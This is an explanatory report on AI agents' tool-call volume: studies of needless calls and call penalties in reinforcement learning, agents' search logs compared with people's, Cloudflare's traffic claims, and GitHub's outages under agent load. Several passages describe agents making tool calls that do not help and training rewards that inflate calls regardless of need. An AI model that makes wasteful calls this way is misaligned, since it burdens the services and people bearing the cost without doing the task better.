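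Some of these calls may have been useful, because a problem counts as simple even if the model solves it without tools in only four of eight attempts. The reported fall in accuracy on simple problems is also probably too large. The team seems to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to score the models without tools, so lucky attempts would raise the score without tools but not the score with tools.

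In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used easier questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in April. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has three levels of difficulty, and its standard prompt neither encourages nor discourages tool use. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls, about two per task. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864.

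Newer models can be more selective and still choose badly. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people and things mentioned in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 searched the web for 32% of them and scored 0.85 out of 1, the same as with no searches. The best policy in hindsight would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 therefore made about the right number of searches, but often for the wrong items. The hindsight score is somewhat inflated because it takes the better of two answers that vary by chance.

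Other models in the test made too few calls. GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30% of the items when 61% would have been best, and one Mistral model never searched. When the researchers forced GPT-OSS-120B to search every time, its factual accuracy got worse on 48 of the 150 items it had already described well.

Offering a model a tool can also change its answers even when it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) offered six models a tool that was related to the question but could not answer it, such as a current-weather lookup for a question about the atmosphere. The models called it in 2.4% to 76% of trials, and the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, yet its correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. In one case it replied that it could only provide weather information.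 A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4%, but such instructions also reduced some tool use on questions that needed the tool.

### Poor judgement and free calls

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of overuse. The first is that models misjudge what they can answer without tools. To measure this, the team had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it had solved in more than 90% of those attempts, but often made none on problems it had solved in less than 20%.

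The team then trained models on pairs of answers to the same problem, teaching them to prefer the answer with few calls over the one with many. In one analysis, calls by ReTool-32B fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%. On three maths benchmarks the fall was smaller, from an average of about 2.9 rounds of calls to 1.4. Training that directly favours fewer calls would probably have reduced them whatever their cause, so misjudgement is still only an inferred cause of the measured mismatch between calls and ability.

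Sun and colleagues found that a model's internal state can be used to predict whether it needs a tool. They recorded the numbers a model computes while reading a question, before it writes anything, and fitted a simple classifier to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier identified which was which 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. The models seem to have this information but make little use of it when deciding whether to call a tool.

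The second proposed cause is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the behaviour behind correct answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, needless calls do not reduce it. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its rounds of tool calls on contest maths problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Accuracy rose too, so some of the extra calls were probably useful. When they continued training with a small penalty for each call, the number fell to 2.77. This cause is better tested than the first, because the researchers changed the reward and compared the results.

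The difference between model groups in the table is weaker evidence because it comes largely from ReTool-32B. The other three models trained by reinforcement learning average 0.87 calls per simple problem, almost the same as the general open models.

Rewarding only correct answers can reduce or increase tool calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, this training pushed tool use towards zero while accuracy improved. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls on a number puzzle rose from below one to about one per attempt, and accuracy also improved. The direction probably depends on whether calls help the model find correct answers during training.

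Rewarding tool calls directly has a clearer effect. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool led to substantially more calls, including on examples the model could already solve. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model first rewarded for using tools still made three to five calls per example after those rewards ended, while a model rewarded only for correct answers made about one.

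### When one more call pays

A reward that charges for calls has the form

R = C − λn

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of calls, and λ is the penalty for each call. If one more call raises the probability of a correct answer from p to q, the expected reward changes by (q − p) − λ, so the call increases the expected reward when q − p is greater than λ.

The following examples use invented probabilities.

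| One more call | p | q | Change in reward, λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator for a long multiplication | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.29 | +0.25 |
| Second calculation to check the first | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Calculator for 12 + 7 | 0.990 | 0.995 | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.045 |

When λ is 0, all three calls are worth making. Raising λ to 0.01 rules out the needless sum but keeps the check, while raising it to 0.05 also rules out the check. A developer who sets λ too high therefore trains the agent to skip verification. A λ based only on the developer's own fees and delays also leaves out the burden on others, such as the time a security team spends on alerts that the calls set off.

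Zeng and colleagues used a variant with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted 0.05 per call only when the answer was correct. This makes the penalty for a call smaller relative to the penalty for an error. For a model that is right 60% of the time without a tool, a first call increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy above about 61.5%.

The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts are all correct but use 0, 1, 2 and 5 calls. Without a penalty for calls, each scores 1 and training favours none of them. With the penalty of 0.05 per call, they score 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75. The average is 0.90, so training favours the first two and discourages the last.

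On three maths benchmarks, the penalty on tool calls reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 5.1 rounds of calls to 1.7, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. On GSM8K, rounds fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and accuracy stayed at 92%, but on the 2024 papers of a harder contest, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, rounds fell by about 61% and average accuracy rose slightly. The experiments used only maths and a Python interpreter, so the penalty might have a different effect on an agent that searches company files.

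Other researchers have tried to penalize only unnecessary calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) deducts 0.5 for each call that a second model judges unnecessary. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows the agent some calls beyond the number in a reference solution, so a task with a four-call solution allows six calls without penalty. According to the paper, without this margin agents would be penalized for legitimate exploration on complex tasks. An agent exploring an unfamiliar database would need such a margin.

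### Prompts, probes and budgets

Telling a model to use tools sparingly is simpler than retraining it, but the instruction also suppresses calls the model needs. Sun and colleagues compared several approaches across six models.

| Change from the standard prompt | Calls per task, all tasks | Accuracy, all tasks | Calls per task, hard tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 points | −0.04 | −1.9 points |
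| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −0.35 | −11.1 points |
| Classifier with an opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

The last method uses the classifier's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model then continues the reply. This avoided about as many calls as the stricter instruction and reduced accuracy much less. In a separate test on web-search tasks, it cut searches by up to 56% without loss. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which vendors of closed models generally do not give customers.

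These averages combine models that responded differently. On Llama-3.3-70B, the stricter instruction barely reduced accuracy on hard tasks and improved it on the others. When the researchers instead asked that model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described tool calls without producing valid ones.

A developer can also cap the number of calls. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested caps of 10 to 50 calls on questions about linked data. The agent was told its cap at the start and warned after using about 80% of it. On a set of 258 questions, a cap of 10 interrupted 118 searches, and accuracy was 63.6%. A cap of 30 interrupted only 11, and higher caps brought no measurable gain. When few searches were interrupted, the agent averaged about 13 rounds of calls, so a cap set at the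 average would have cut off many of the longer searches.

Raising the cap on tool calls has little effect on an agent that stays well below it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.77 searches per question with a cap of 30 and 14.24 with a cap of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. The paper argues for telling agents how much of their budget remains so that they can plan their searches around it.

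### Errors, checks and repeated reads

Faulty results also lead to more calls. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a code-execution tool and a second model that summarised documents. They made the tools return plausible errors. The models often made more calls than they did with correct results, and nearly all of them did so with the code tool. The researchers changed only the results, so this is direct evidence that the errors caused the extra calls. The models still put the false information in 68.0% of their final answers with web search and 35.5% with the code tool.

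The team also told six of the models to check conflicting results with further calls. The share of answers containing false information fell from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% with search, while accuracy when the tool results were correct hardly changed. The experiment compared accuracy and errors, not call counts, but the instruction presumably raised the number of calls. If so, some of the extra calls prevented mistakes.

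In coding agents, much of the repetition is rereading files. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that 834 of Claude Sonnet 4's 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files it had already read during the task. They say an agent may reread a file because the earlier text is buried in a long prompt, because the file may have changed, or to confirm an edit. An edit based on an outdated copy can also fail, so the agent has to reread the file and retry. They did not count how many rereads each reason accounted for.

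Limits on prompt length probably add to the repetition, because an agent that no longer has a file's text in its prompt must read it again. When Zheng and colleagues replaced older parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's history with summaries, the average number of cycles per task rose from 41.5 to 53.5, while the success rate stayed almost the same. Dropping the oldest messages instead lowered the average slightly, to 40.3, so shorter histories do not always lengthen the work. The comparison also does not show how many of the cycles added with summaries were repeated reads.

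*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines waste more narrowly, as a request for part of a file that the agent has already received and that has not changed since. The paper tests Ledger, a program that records what an agent has read and edited, on 500 software-repair tasks.

| Agent and model | Redundant reads without Ledger | With Ledger | Tasks solved without Ledger | With Ledger |
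|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 1,875 | 1,421 | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 5,840 | 3,790 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 5,097 | 4,784 | 74.8% | 78.2% |

Without Ledger, the agents made between 4 and 12 redundant reads per task, or about one for every five requests to the model.

Ledger treats a repeated call as waste only if its result cannot have changed. If an agent tries to reread unchanged text that is still in its prompt, Ledger points it to the earlier result, but allows the read if the agent requests it again. Ledger lets agents rerun tests, since an edit may have changed the result, and adds a note that the rerun may be unnecessary if there has been no edit.

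Fewer calls alone do not explain the improvement in solved tasks. GPT-5 mini solved as many tasks with only Ledger's command screening as with the full system, even though requests to the model rose from about 10,100 to 10,800. Each configuration ran only once per task, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Agents can also do less repeated reading while doing more useful checking. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a way of collecting coding traces for training that reduced repeated reads and increased the share of edited solutions that the agent tested after its last edit. Some measures of waste would not distinguish repeated reading from useful checking. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) counts every call after the agent's last successful code change or passed test as unproductive, except for submitting the work. Under that rule, a final look at the file to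 confirm an edit is unproductive.

A method that reduces an agent's tool calls can increase the load on the system that handles them. Zheng and colleagues built CORVUS, a program that lets an agent register a file once and then puts the current version into every prompt. It reduced duplicate reads by 22% to 86% across four models, with similar success rates. But CORVUS rereads every registered file before each cycle. For Claude Sonnet 4, with an average of 4.84 registered files and 26 cycles, that is about 126 file reads per task. Without CORVUS, the agent made about 8 calls per task to its file-reading tool, if the 3,207 reads cover all 382 tasks in the benchmark. The extra reads are quick and harmless on a developer's own computer. If the files were on a company server, though, the server could log about 15 times as many reads even though the agent made fewer tool calls.

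## Agents and people using search engines

Researchers have studied people's search logs for decades, so search is one of the few activities where agents can be compared with a long record of human behavior. Logs published in 2026 suggest that an agent usually sends one to five queries per run, not many more than a person sends. A few runs include dozens or hundreds of queries, and these can account for a large share of all searches.

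### Recording the searches of small models

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded how small open models search when they answer questions. These models put tags around each query to separate it from the rest of their text. The team's software used these tags to copy each query as the model wrote it, and noted which documents the search tool returned. It also kept runs that stopped before reaching an answer.

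Two of the agents used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, called Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B here. The third, AutoRefine, also had 3 billion parameters and summarised the documents after each search. About 101,000 of the questions were short and factual, and 96,448 were open-ended.

| Questions | Agent | Mean searches | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 4.30 | 85 |
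| Open-ended | Qwen-3B | 0.52 | 6.58 | 186 |
| Open-ended | AutoRefine | 0.32 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Short factual | Qwen-7B | 1.42 | 1.27 | 8 |
| Short factual | Qwen-3B | 0.10 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Short factual | AutoRefine | 0.45 | 0.89 | 54 |

The paper's reported means do not match its totals, and it is unclear why. Dividing all search calls on open-ended questions by the number of questions gives 3.06 for Qwen-7B and 0.05 for Qwen-3B. By either set of figures, Qwen-3B rarely searched and Qwen-7B searched two or three times per question.

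People typically give up after reformulating a query two or three times, according to a 2013 study that Pezzuti and colleagues cite. Someone who stops after the third reformulation has sent four queries, and Qwen-3B sent more than 46 times as many in its longest run. Such long runs often occur when an agent fails to settle on a good answer.

### Why the average is misleading

A few runs with many searches can produce a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation above 6. Suppose that 994 of 1,000 runs make no search and the other six make 85 each. The mean is then 0.51 and the standard deviation is 6.56, almost the same as Qwen-3B's figures.

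An alert set four standard deviations above this mean goes off at 27 searches. In the example, 0.6% of runs trigger it, nearly 190 times the share expected under a normal distribution. A run with 25 searches, about 50 times the average, does not.

The threshold is also unstable because it depends on a few long runs. If the next 1,000 runs included three long ones, the same formula would set the alert at 19 searches. If they included twelve, it would set the alert at 38, even though the typical run would be the same.

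Percentiles usually describe such data better, but they can also miss a small share of runs with very high counts. In the example, even the 99th percentile is zero. An administrator would learn more from the share of runs that search at all, the longest runs, and the share of all searches that come from the top 1% of runs, which is 100% in the example.

### Fourteen million requests from working agents

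The small models answered fixed sets of questions in a laboratory. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside users' agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on agents, between June and December 2025. The logs do not show which models the agents used. Fewer than 0.4% of sampled queries resembled questions from four well-known benchmarks, so most of the traffic probably was not benchmark testing.

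The team grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions. A classifier judged whether each query continued the topic of a recent one from the same network address, and a gap of more than ten minutes always started a new session. Studies of people usually allow gaps of up to 30 minutes within a session.

About 48% of the agent sessions had a single query, compared with 77.6% in the human logs that Ning and colleagues used for reference. Dividing the agents' total requests by the number of sessions gives an average of at most 3.6 per session, about twice the 1.7 queries that people averaged. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from studies published in 1999 and 2014, and the rules for defining a session differ.

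Among sessions with more than one query, 90% had ten or fewer, so about 5% of all sessions had more than ten. The paper does not report how many requests these long sessions made, but its other figures allow an estimate. Single-query sessions account for about 1.9 million requests. Sessions of two to ten queries averaged about four queries each in a labelled sample, which implies another 7.5 million. That leaves up to 5 million requests for the long sessions, or up to about 25 each, so the longest 5% of sessions may have produced as much as a third of the traffic.

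This estimate is an upper limit because some of the 5 million requests were internal tests or bursts of repeated queries, which the researchers removed before grouping the rest into sessions. Some long sessions may also combine several tasks. The researchers checked 100 sessions by hand and found a single objective in each only after excluding four unusually long ones.

The agents also searched quickly. The next query in a session came within ten seconds 56% of the time, and within a minute 89% of the time. On average, each of the 558 network addresses in the log sent almost 26,000 requests over the six months. A rate limit or threshold applied to an address would therefore count many sessions together, and possibly many agents.

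### Repeated and reworded queries

Ning and colleagues had a language model label how each query differed from the one before, using sessions of two to ten queries.

| Change from the previous query | Share of changes | Overlap in documents returned |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a related aspect | 37% | 7% |
| Repeated the same request, often in other words | 32% | 78% |
| Added detail | 22% | 23% |
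| Removed detail | 9% | 23% |

One agent, for example, searched for "Handi-Snacks parent company" and then "Who owns Handi-Snacks". Repetition was most common in fact-finding sessions, where it made up 34% of changes overall and 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that called for comparison or analysis, it made up 18%. The logs don't show whether an agent was checking an answer or was stuck. Both also occurred among the agents that made needless tool calls.

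Counting identical queries would miss much of this repetition. Pezzuti and colleagues found that, on the open-ended questions, exact repeats within a session made up 5% of agents' queries and 12% of people's. But the agents' queries for the same question shared 35% to 83% of their words, depending on the question set. The agents often tried a new wording and then returned to an earlier query, whereas people who repeated a query were usually asking for more results.

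The number of queries is also a poor guide to how much an agent retrieves. In Ning and colleagues' logs, how-to and fact-finding sessions both averaged about four queries, but how-to sessions requested an average of 37 documents per query and fact-finding sessions about 8. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 140 documents per how-to session and 31 per fact-finding session. The number of documents requested per query changed during only 1.35% of sessions, so the agents' developers had probably fixed it in advance.

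### Searches by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek

Commercial assistants are closer to what companies deploy than Qwen-3B is. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four assistants, who requested copies of their own data and donated them. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its developer interface. Half of those prompts had triggered a search in ChatGPT, so the set called for searching more often than ordinary use does.

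| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations: replies that used search | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Queries per reply with search | 3.07 | 1.80 | 4.55 | 2.63 |
| Results returned per reply with search | 43.2 | 16.6 | 40.7 | 14.4 |
| Same 1,000 prompts: prompts that led to a search | 140 | 825 | 766 | 584 |
| Queries per searched prompt | 2.11 | 2.42 | 3.80 | 2.84 |
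| Total queries | 279 | 2,000 | 2,885 | 1,657 |

A human search session averaged 1.7 queries. When the assistants searched, they averaged 1.1 to 2.7 times as many per reply. The ratio per session may be higher, because a conversation can include several replies with searches. But more than nine in ten replies involved no search. Harder questions require more searching. In the experiment on tool budgets described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question.

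The assistants differed most in how often they searched. On the same 1,000 prompts, Grok sent about ten times as many queries as OpenAI's model, because it searched on 5.5 times as many prompts and sent 1.8 times as many queries each time. A threshold based on one company's model could therefore be far too low or too high for another's.

A vendor can also change how often a model searches by changing its instructions, without changing the model itself. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, and the number of prompts on which it searched fell from 634 to 478. A baseline recorded before such a change would be out of date.

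The donated data include ChatGPT's queries for only about 37% of the replies that used search. The paper also reports 4,092 queries for DeepSeek but notes elsewhere that DeepSeek's exports do not include queries, so the figure of 2.63 is doubtful. The test with identical prompts did not use those exports and produced a similar figure, 2.84.

Two assistants that send the same number of queries can also produce different peaks in traffic. In the donated conversations, Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three assistants often sent several at once. A limit on requests per second could delay those three even when they send few queries overall.

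### Five sites or 5,000

These counts are far below the best-known estimate of how much agents browse. In March 2026, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said at the SXSW festival that a person shopping for a digital camera might visit five websites, while an agent might visit 5,000. Slashdot's *Online Bot Traffic Will Exceed Human Traffic By 2027, Cloudflare CEO Says* and Search Engine Land both quote this estimate, but neither quotation refers to any data.

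Cloudflare does not appear to have published measurements that support this claim. Its report on the past year's traffic, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), has no figure for requests or sites per task. The charts in Cloudflare's *AI Insights* divide AI traffic by bot, crawl purpose and content type, among other categories, but not by task.

Judging by the search studies, 5,000 sites would be extreme. ChatGPT received an average of 43 results per reply with search. If it had opened them all and each had been on a different site, it would have visited about nine times the five sites in Prince's example. At 14 results per query, it would need more than 350 queries to find 5,000 sites, and the real number would be higher because the ten most frequent sites supplied 21% of its results. In *The web’s top user?*, Sandi Besen of IBM Research gives a much lower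 estimate of about 20 searches by a research agent, though that was also a remark in conversation.

A search provider can return a website's text from its own index, so a search result doesn't always mean that the website received a request at the time. Prince also spoke of sites rather than backend requests, and one visit can cause many backend requests.

An agent could still visit thousands of sites if a user asked for the price of a camera at every shop in Europe, and a developer could run hundreds of agents on one question. But the published search logs don't support Prince's claim that agents would "often" visit 1,000 times as many sites as people.

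### Why Cloudflare's traffic share cannot settle the ratio

In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that automated requests had overtaken human ones. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the automated share as 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. That share includes crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk to build search indexes or train AI models.

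Crawlers seem to make up much of the automated traffic. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) reports that bots collecting training data accounted for 50.6% of automated traffic and search bots for 10.7%. Weiss and colleagues give a similar figure for training, 52%, but only as a share of crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. PPC Land's percentages may have the same narrower base. Weiss and colleagues put crawlers that mix training with search or agent use at more than 36%, but they still call all non-human traffic "agent traffic".

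Crawlers and other bots were already numerous before agents became common. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* cites Cloudflare's review of 2025, in which non-AI bots made more page requests than people at the start of the year. AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests over the full year.

As with MotherDuck's query totals, even an exact count of agents' requests would not give the number per task. Let A be the requests from agents and H those from people, and let N_A and N_H be the numbers of tasks each group carried out. The ratio of requests per task is

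(A / N_A) / (H / N_H) = (A / H) × (N_H / N_A)

The 57.5% figure combines A with requests from crawlers and other bots, and it doesn't measure N_A or N_H. The table below uses invented numbers for a million requests, of which 575,000 are automated and 425,000 come from people. People carry out 85,000 tasks, at five requests per task.

| Requests from agents | Agent tasks | Requests per agent task | Multiple of a person's requests |
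|---|---|---|---|
| 28,750 | 5,750 | 5 | 1 |
| 28,750 | 575 | 50 | 10 |
| 287,500 | 57,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 575,000 | 115 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

All four rows fit Cloudflare's figure. In the last row, agents send every automated request, yet people carry out 739 tasks for each one done by an agent. If crawlers sent some of those requests, agents would carry out even fewer tasks at a ratio of 1,000.

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a finding by the security company HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. This almost 80-fold increase does not show how many calls an agent makes compared with a person, because it could come entirely from more people using agents. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security measured.

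The split between people and bots is uncertain. The technology company Thales dates the crossover to 2023, and Prince called Cloudflare's data "a bit messy". Agents that operate an ordinary browser can pass for people, so some of the 42.5% counted as human may be theirs. To measure requests per task, Cloudflare would also have to link requests from the same task, even when an agent spread them across many websites, some outside Cloudflare's network.

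## GitHub and consumer websites under agent traffic

Cloudflare sees parts of tasks across many websites, but the operator of a single site can follow everything a visitor does there. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, has described in detail how agents strain a system that people also use. Shops and phone companies have a harder problem, because some visitors that claim to be agents are attackers and some agents look like people.

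### GitHub's plan for 30 times the load

In October 2025, GitHub began work to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its existing scale. Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, wrote in *An update on GitHub availability* (2026) that the main reason was a sharp acceleration in software development with agents since the second half of December 2025. New projects, automated requests and pull requests (proposed changes to a project that other developers can review before they are added) were all growing quickly.

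Monthly commits (saved sets of changes) kept growing after that post, from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to a GitHub statement quoted in Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*.

Fedorov did not say how many requests an agent makes per task or what share of commits come from agents. In ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*, Jamie Beckland of APIContext says commits grew 1,400% from 2025 to 2026 and attributes most of the growth to AI tools, but the article does not explain how he arrived at either claim.

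Commit and pull request counts also give little idea of how much work GitHub's systems do. Fedorov lists 12 parts of GitHub that one pull request can touch, including file storage, permissions, search, notifications, background jobs and databases. When an agent opens a pull request, GitHub may have to store the changes, check whether they conflict with the main version, notify reviewers and start automated tests. If a test fails and the agent submits a correction, GitHub repeats many of these steps. Its systems might log dozens of backend requests for two tool calls in the agent's trace.

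### How retries turn a small overload into a large one

Programs usually repeat a request that fails, which adds load when a service is already overloaded. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100 new ones. Programs resend the 100 that fail in the next second, when another 1,100 new requests arrive, so the service receives 1,200. By the tenth second it receives 2,000 and half of them fail, although new demand is still 1,100 a second. If new demand then drops to 900 a second, the retries take another ten seconds to clear. Real systems often do worse, because an overloaded server spends time on requests that it never finishes.

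Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a client program, GitHub's gateway and an internal service each try three times, and the database fails every time, a single tool call produces 27 database queries.

GitHub's outage of nearly eight hours on 17 August 2026 involved both kinds of growth. A new peak in traffic overloaded one data centre's load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests. A supporting component had failed to scale up, according to GitHub's availability report for August 2026. Sign-in checks for many services ran through the same machines and began to fail, and client programs retried.

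The service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, normally received 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second but received 70,000 to 100,000 during an outage, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. GitHub blamed a fault in how the code editor VS Code retried requests.

Ordinary retries would not explain a tenfold rise unless nearly everything was failing. If a share f of requests fails and clients repeat each one until it succeeds, the total number of requests is

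N / (1 − f)

where N is the number of original requests. About 20% of GitHub's web requests failed at the peak, which would raise the total by only 25%. A tenfold rise would need a failure rate of 90%. The token service may have been failing that often, or the faulty editors may have repeated their requests needlessly.

When a server is failing, developers who are doing nothing unusual can therefore send ten times their normal number of requests. A threshold on requests per account would flag many of them. Agents can add another layer of retries, since a model that receives an error may call the tool again after the underlying program has already retried.

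GitHub's remedies included retry limits and retry budgets. A retry limit caps the attempts for one request, and a retry budget caps retries as a share of requests. With a budget of 10%, a program that sends 1,000 new requests a second can add no more than 100 retries a second, however many requests fail.

### Refusing requests sooner and more selectively

By June 2026, GitHub handled about 97% of its API rate limiting at the gateway, which receives requests before the main application does. According to GitHub's availability report for that month, these decisions no longer compete with the application's own work. Before the move, the processes that served accepted requests also spent time refusing others, so a client far over its limit could still slow the service for everyone else.

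Rate limits do not prevent an overload when many clients each stay within their allowance. If 10,000 agents each make 5,000 permitted requests an hour, the service receives almost 14,000 requests a second. Load shedding handles this by dropping the least important work when capacity runs short, regardless of who sent it. In June, GitHub was testing a version that dropped low-priority database queries, using 5% of its production traffic. By August, it had also built load shedding into the edge of its network and used it during that month's outages.

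Some limits still depended on engineers' judgement during an incident. On 26 August, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated tests and other jobs. Nothing slowed the incoming work automatically, and the engineers at first set their manual limits slightly too high to protect the database. On 6 August, internal rate limits had slowed recovery from a backlog of jobs until the engineers raised them.

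Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who worked on overload protection at Google, thought GitHub was wrong to treat the August outages as a shortage of capacity. In a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage* (2026), he argued that an overloaded system should reject its lowest-priority traffic and that clients should not retry rejected requests. A reader who manages GitHub systems for an employer asked how GitHub could decide which paying customer's work mattered least. Agents make that decision harder because requests from one developer's account may include both an urgent repair and an agent's optional exploration.

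GitHub can also block a specific pattern of traffic. On 8 June, automated requests from signed-out visitors overloaded the servers that GitHub reserves for them. Over about two hours, 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages timed out, with a peak of 34%. Signed-in users were unaffected, but some automated jobs that downloaded released software failed. Engineers identified the pattern and blocked it at the load balancers and in the application. GitHub described the traffic as abusive and did not attribute it to AI agents. It suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in the failure of its search system on 27 April.

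High volume can also hide faults from GitHub's own monitoring. In August, the company began measuring failed merges, reviews and comments separately, because many successful reads could conceal failed writes. Suppose GitHub serves 990,000 reads, of which 0.1% fail, and attempts 10,000 merges, of which half fail. The combined error rate is only 0.6%. If agents triple the number of reads, the combined rate falls to 0.27%, even though half of the merges still fail.

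The number of incidents is a poor guide to whether these changes worked. GitHub's availability report for April 2026 lists four incidents in October 2025 and ten in April. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two in September and eight in October. In April, GitHub promised to announce small incidents as well as large ones, which could raise the count by itself. Four of June's six incidents also had causes other than traffic, such as a faulty configuration or a failure at an AI model supplier.

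### Blocking rules that outlasted their purpose

Emergency blocks can keep rejecting requests long after an attack ends. Some people who followed ordinary links to GitHub received a "too many requests" error after viewing only a few pages. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* traces the errors to rules that engineers added during past attacks and never removed.

The rules looked for a technical fingerprint, a combination of features that identifies a type of client program, and for patterns specific to how GitHub works. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of requests with a suspicious fingerprint also matched those patterns, and GitHub blocked every request that matched both. In the hour before engineers removed them, the outdated rules wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests.

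That is close to the false alarm rate of 3.2 in 100,000 used earlier for a threshold four standard deviations above the mean. At a billion requests a day, it would mean 30,000 to 40,000 wrongful refusals. Because the rules matched features of the client program, the same visitors probably met the error repeatedly while most visitors never saw it. An agent that sends 500 requests through an affected program would risk a wrongful refusal 100 times as often as a person who sends five.

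GitHub's engineers struggled to find the faulty rules because several layers of the company's infrastructure can refuse a request, and each keeps its logs in a different format. GitHub now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them. Reviewing old rules matters more as people adopt new tools, because a fingerprint once used almost entirely by attackers may later belong to an ordinary agent.

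### A phone company, a marketplace and a consumer brand

GitHub's engineers mainly had to keep the service running, but on a consumer website, a program that signs in may be the customer's own agent or a thief's software using the customer's password. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes three customer cases published in 2026 by Cequence, which sells bot protection. Cequence chose the cases, did not name the customers and has an interest in showing that conventional detection fails.

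| | Telecom carrier | Online marketplace | Consumer brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported volume | 19,000–32,000 requests a day | 414,210 visits in a week | 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days |
| Average per day | 19,000–32,000 | About 59,000 | About 113,000 |
| Identity presented | An ordinary desktop browser | A well-known consumer AI agent | Not reported |
| Cequence's conclusion | A harmless personal agent | An attack with stolen passwords | Unauthorised logins |

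The carrier's new traffic appeared in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. It grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills, checked whether phones were eligible for trade-in and put devices in shopping carts. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

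Daily traffic in the period that followed was at least 190 times as high as in the first days, so a threshold based on those first days would have triggered alerts throughout. The increase probably came from more customers using the new agent.

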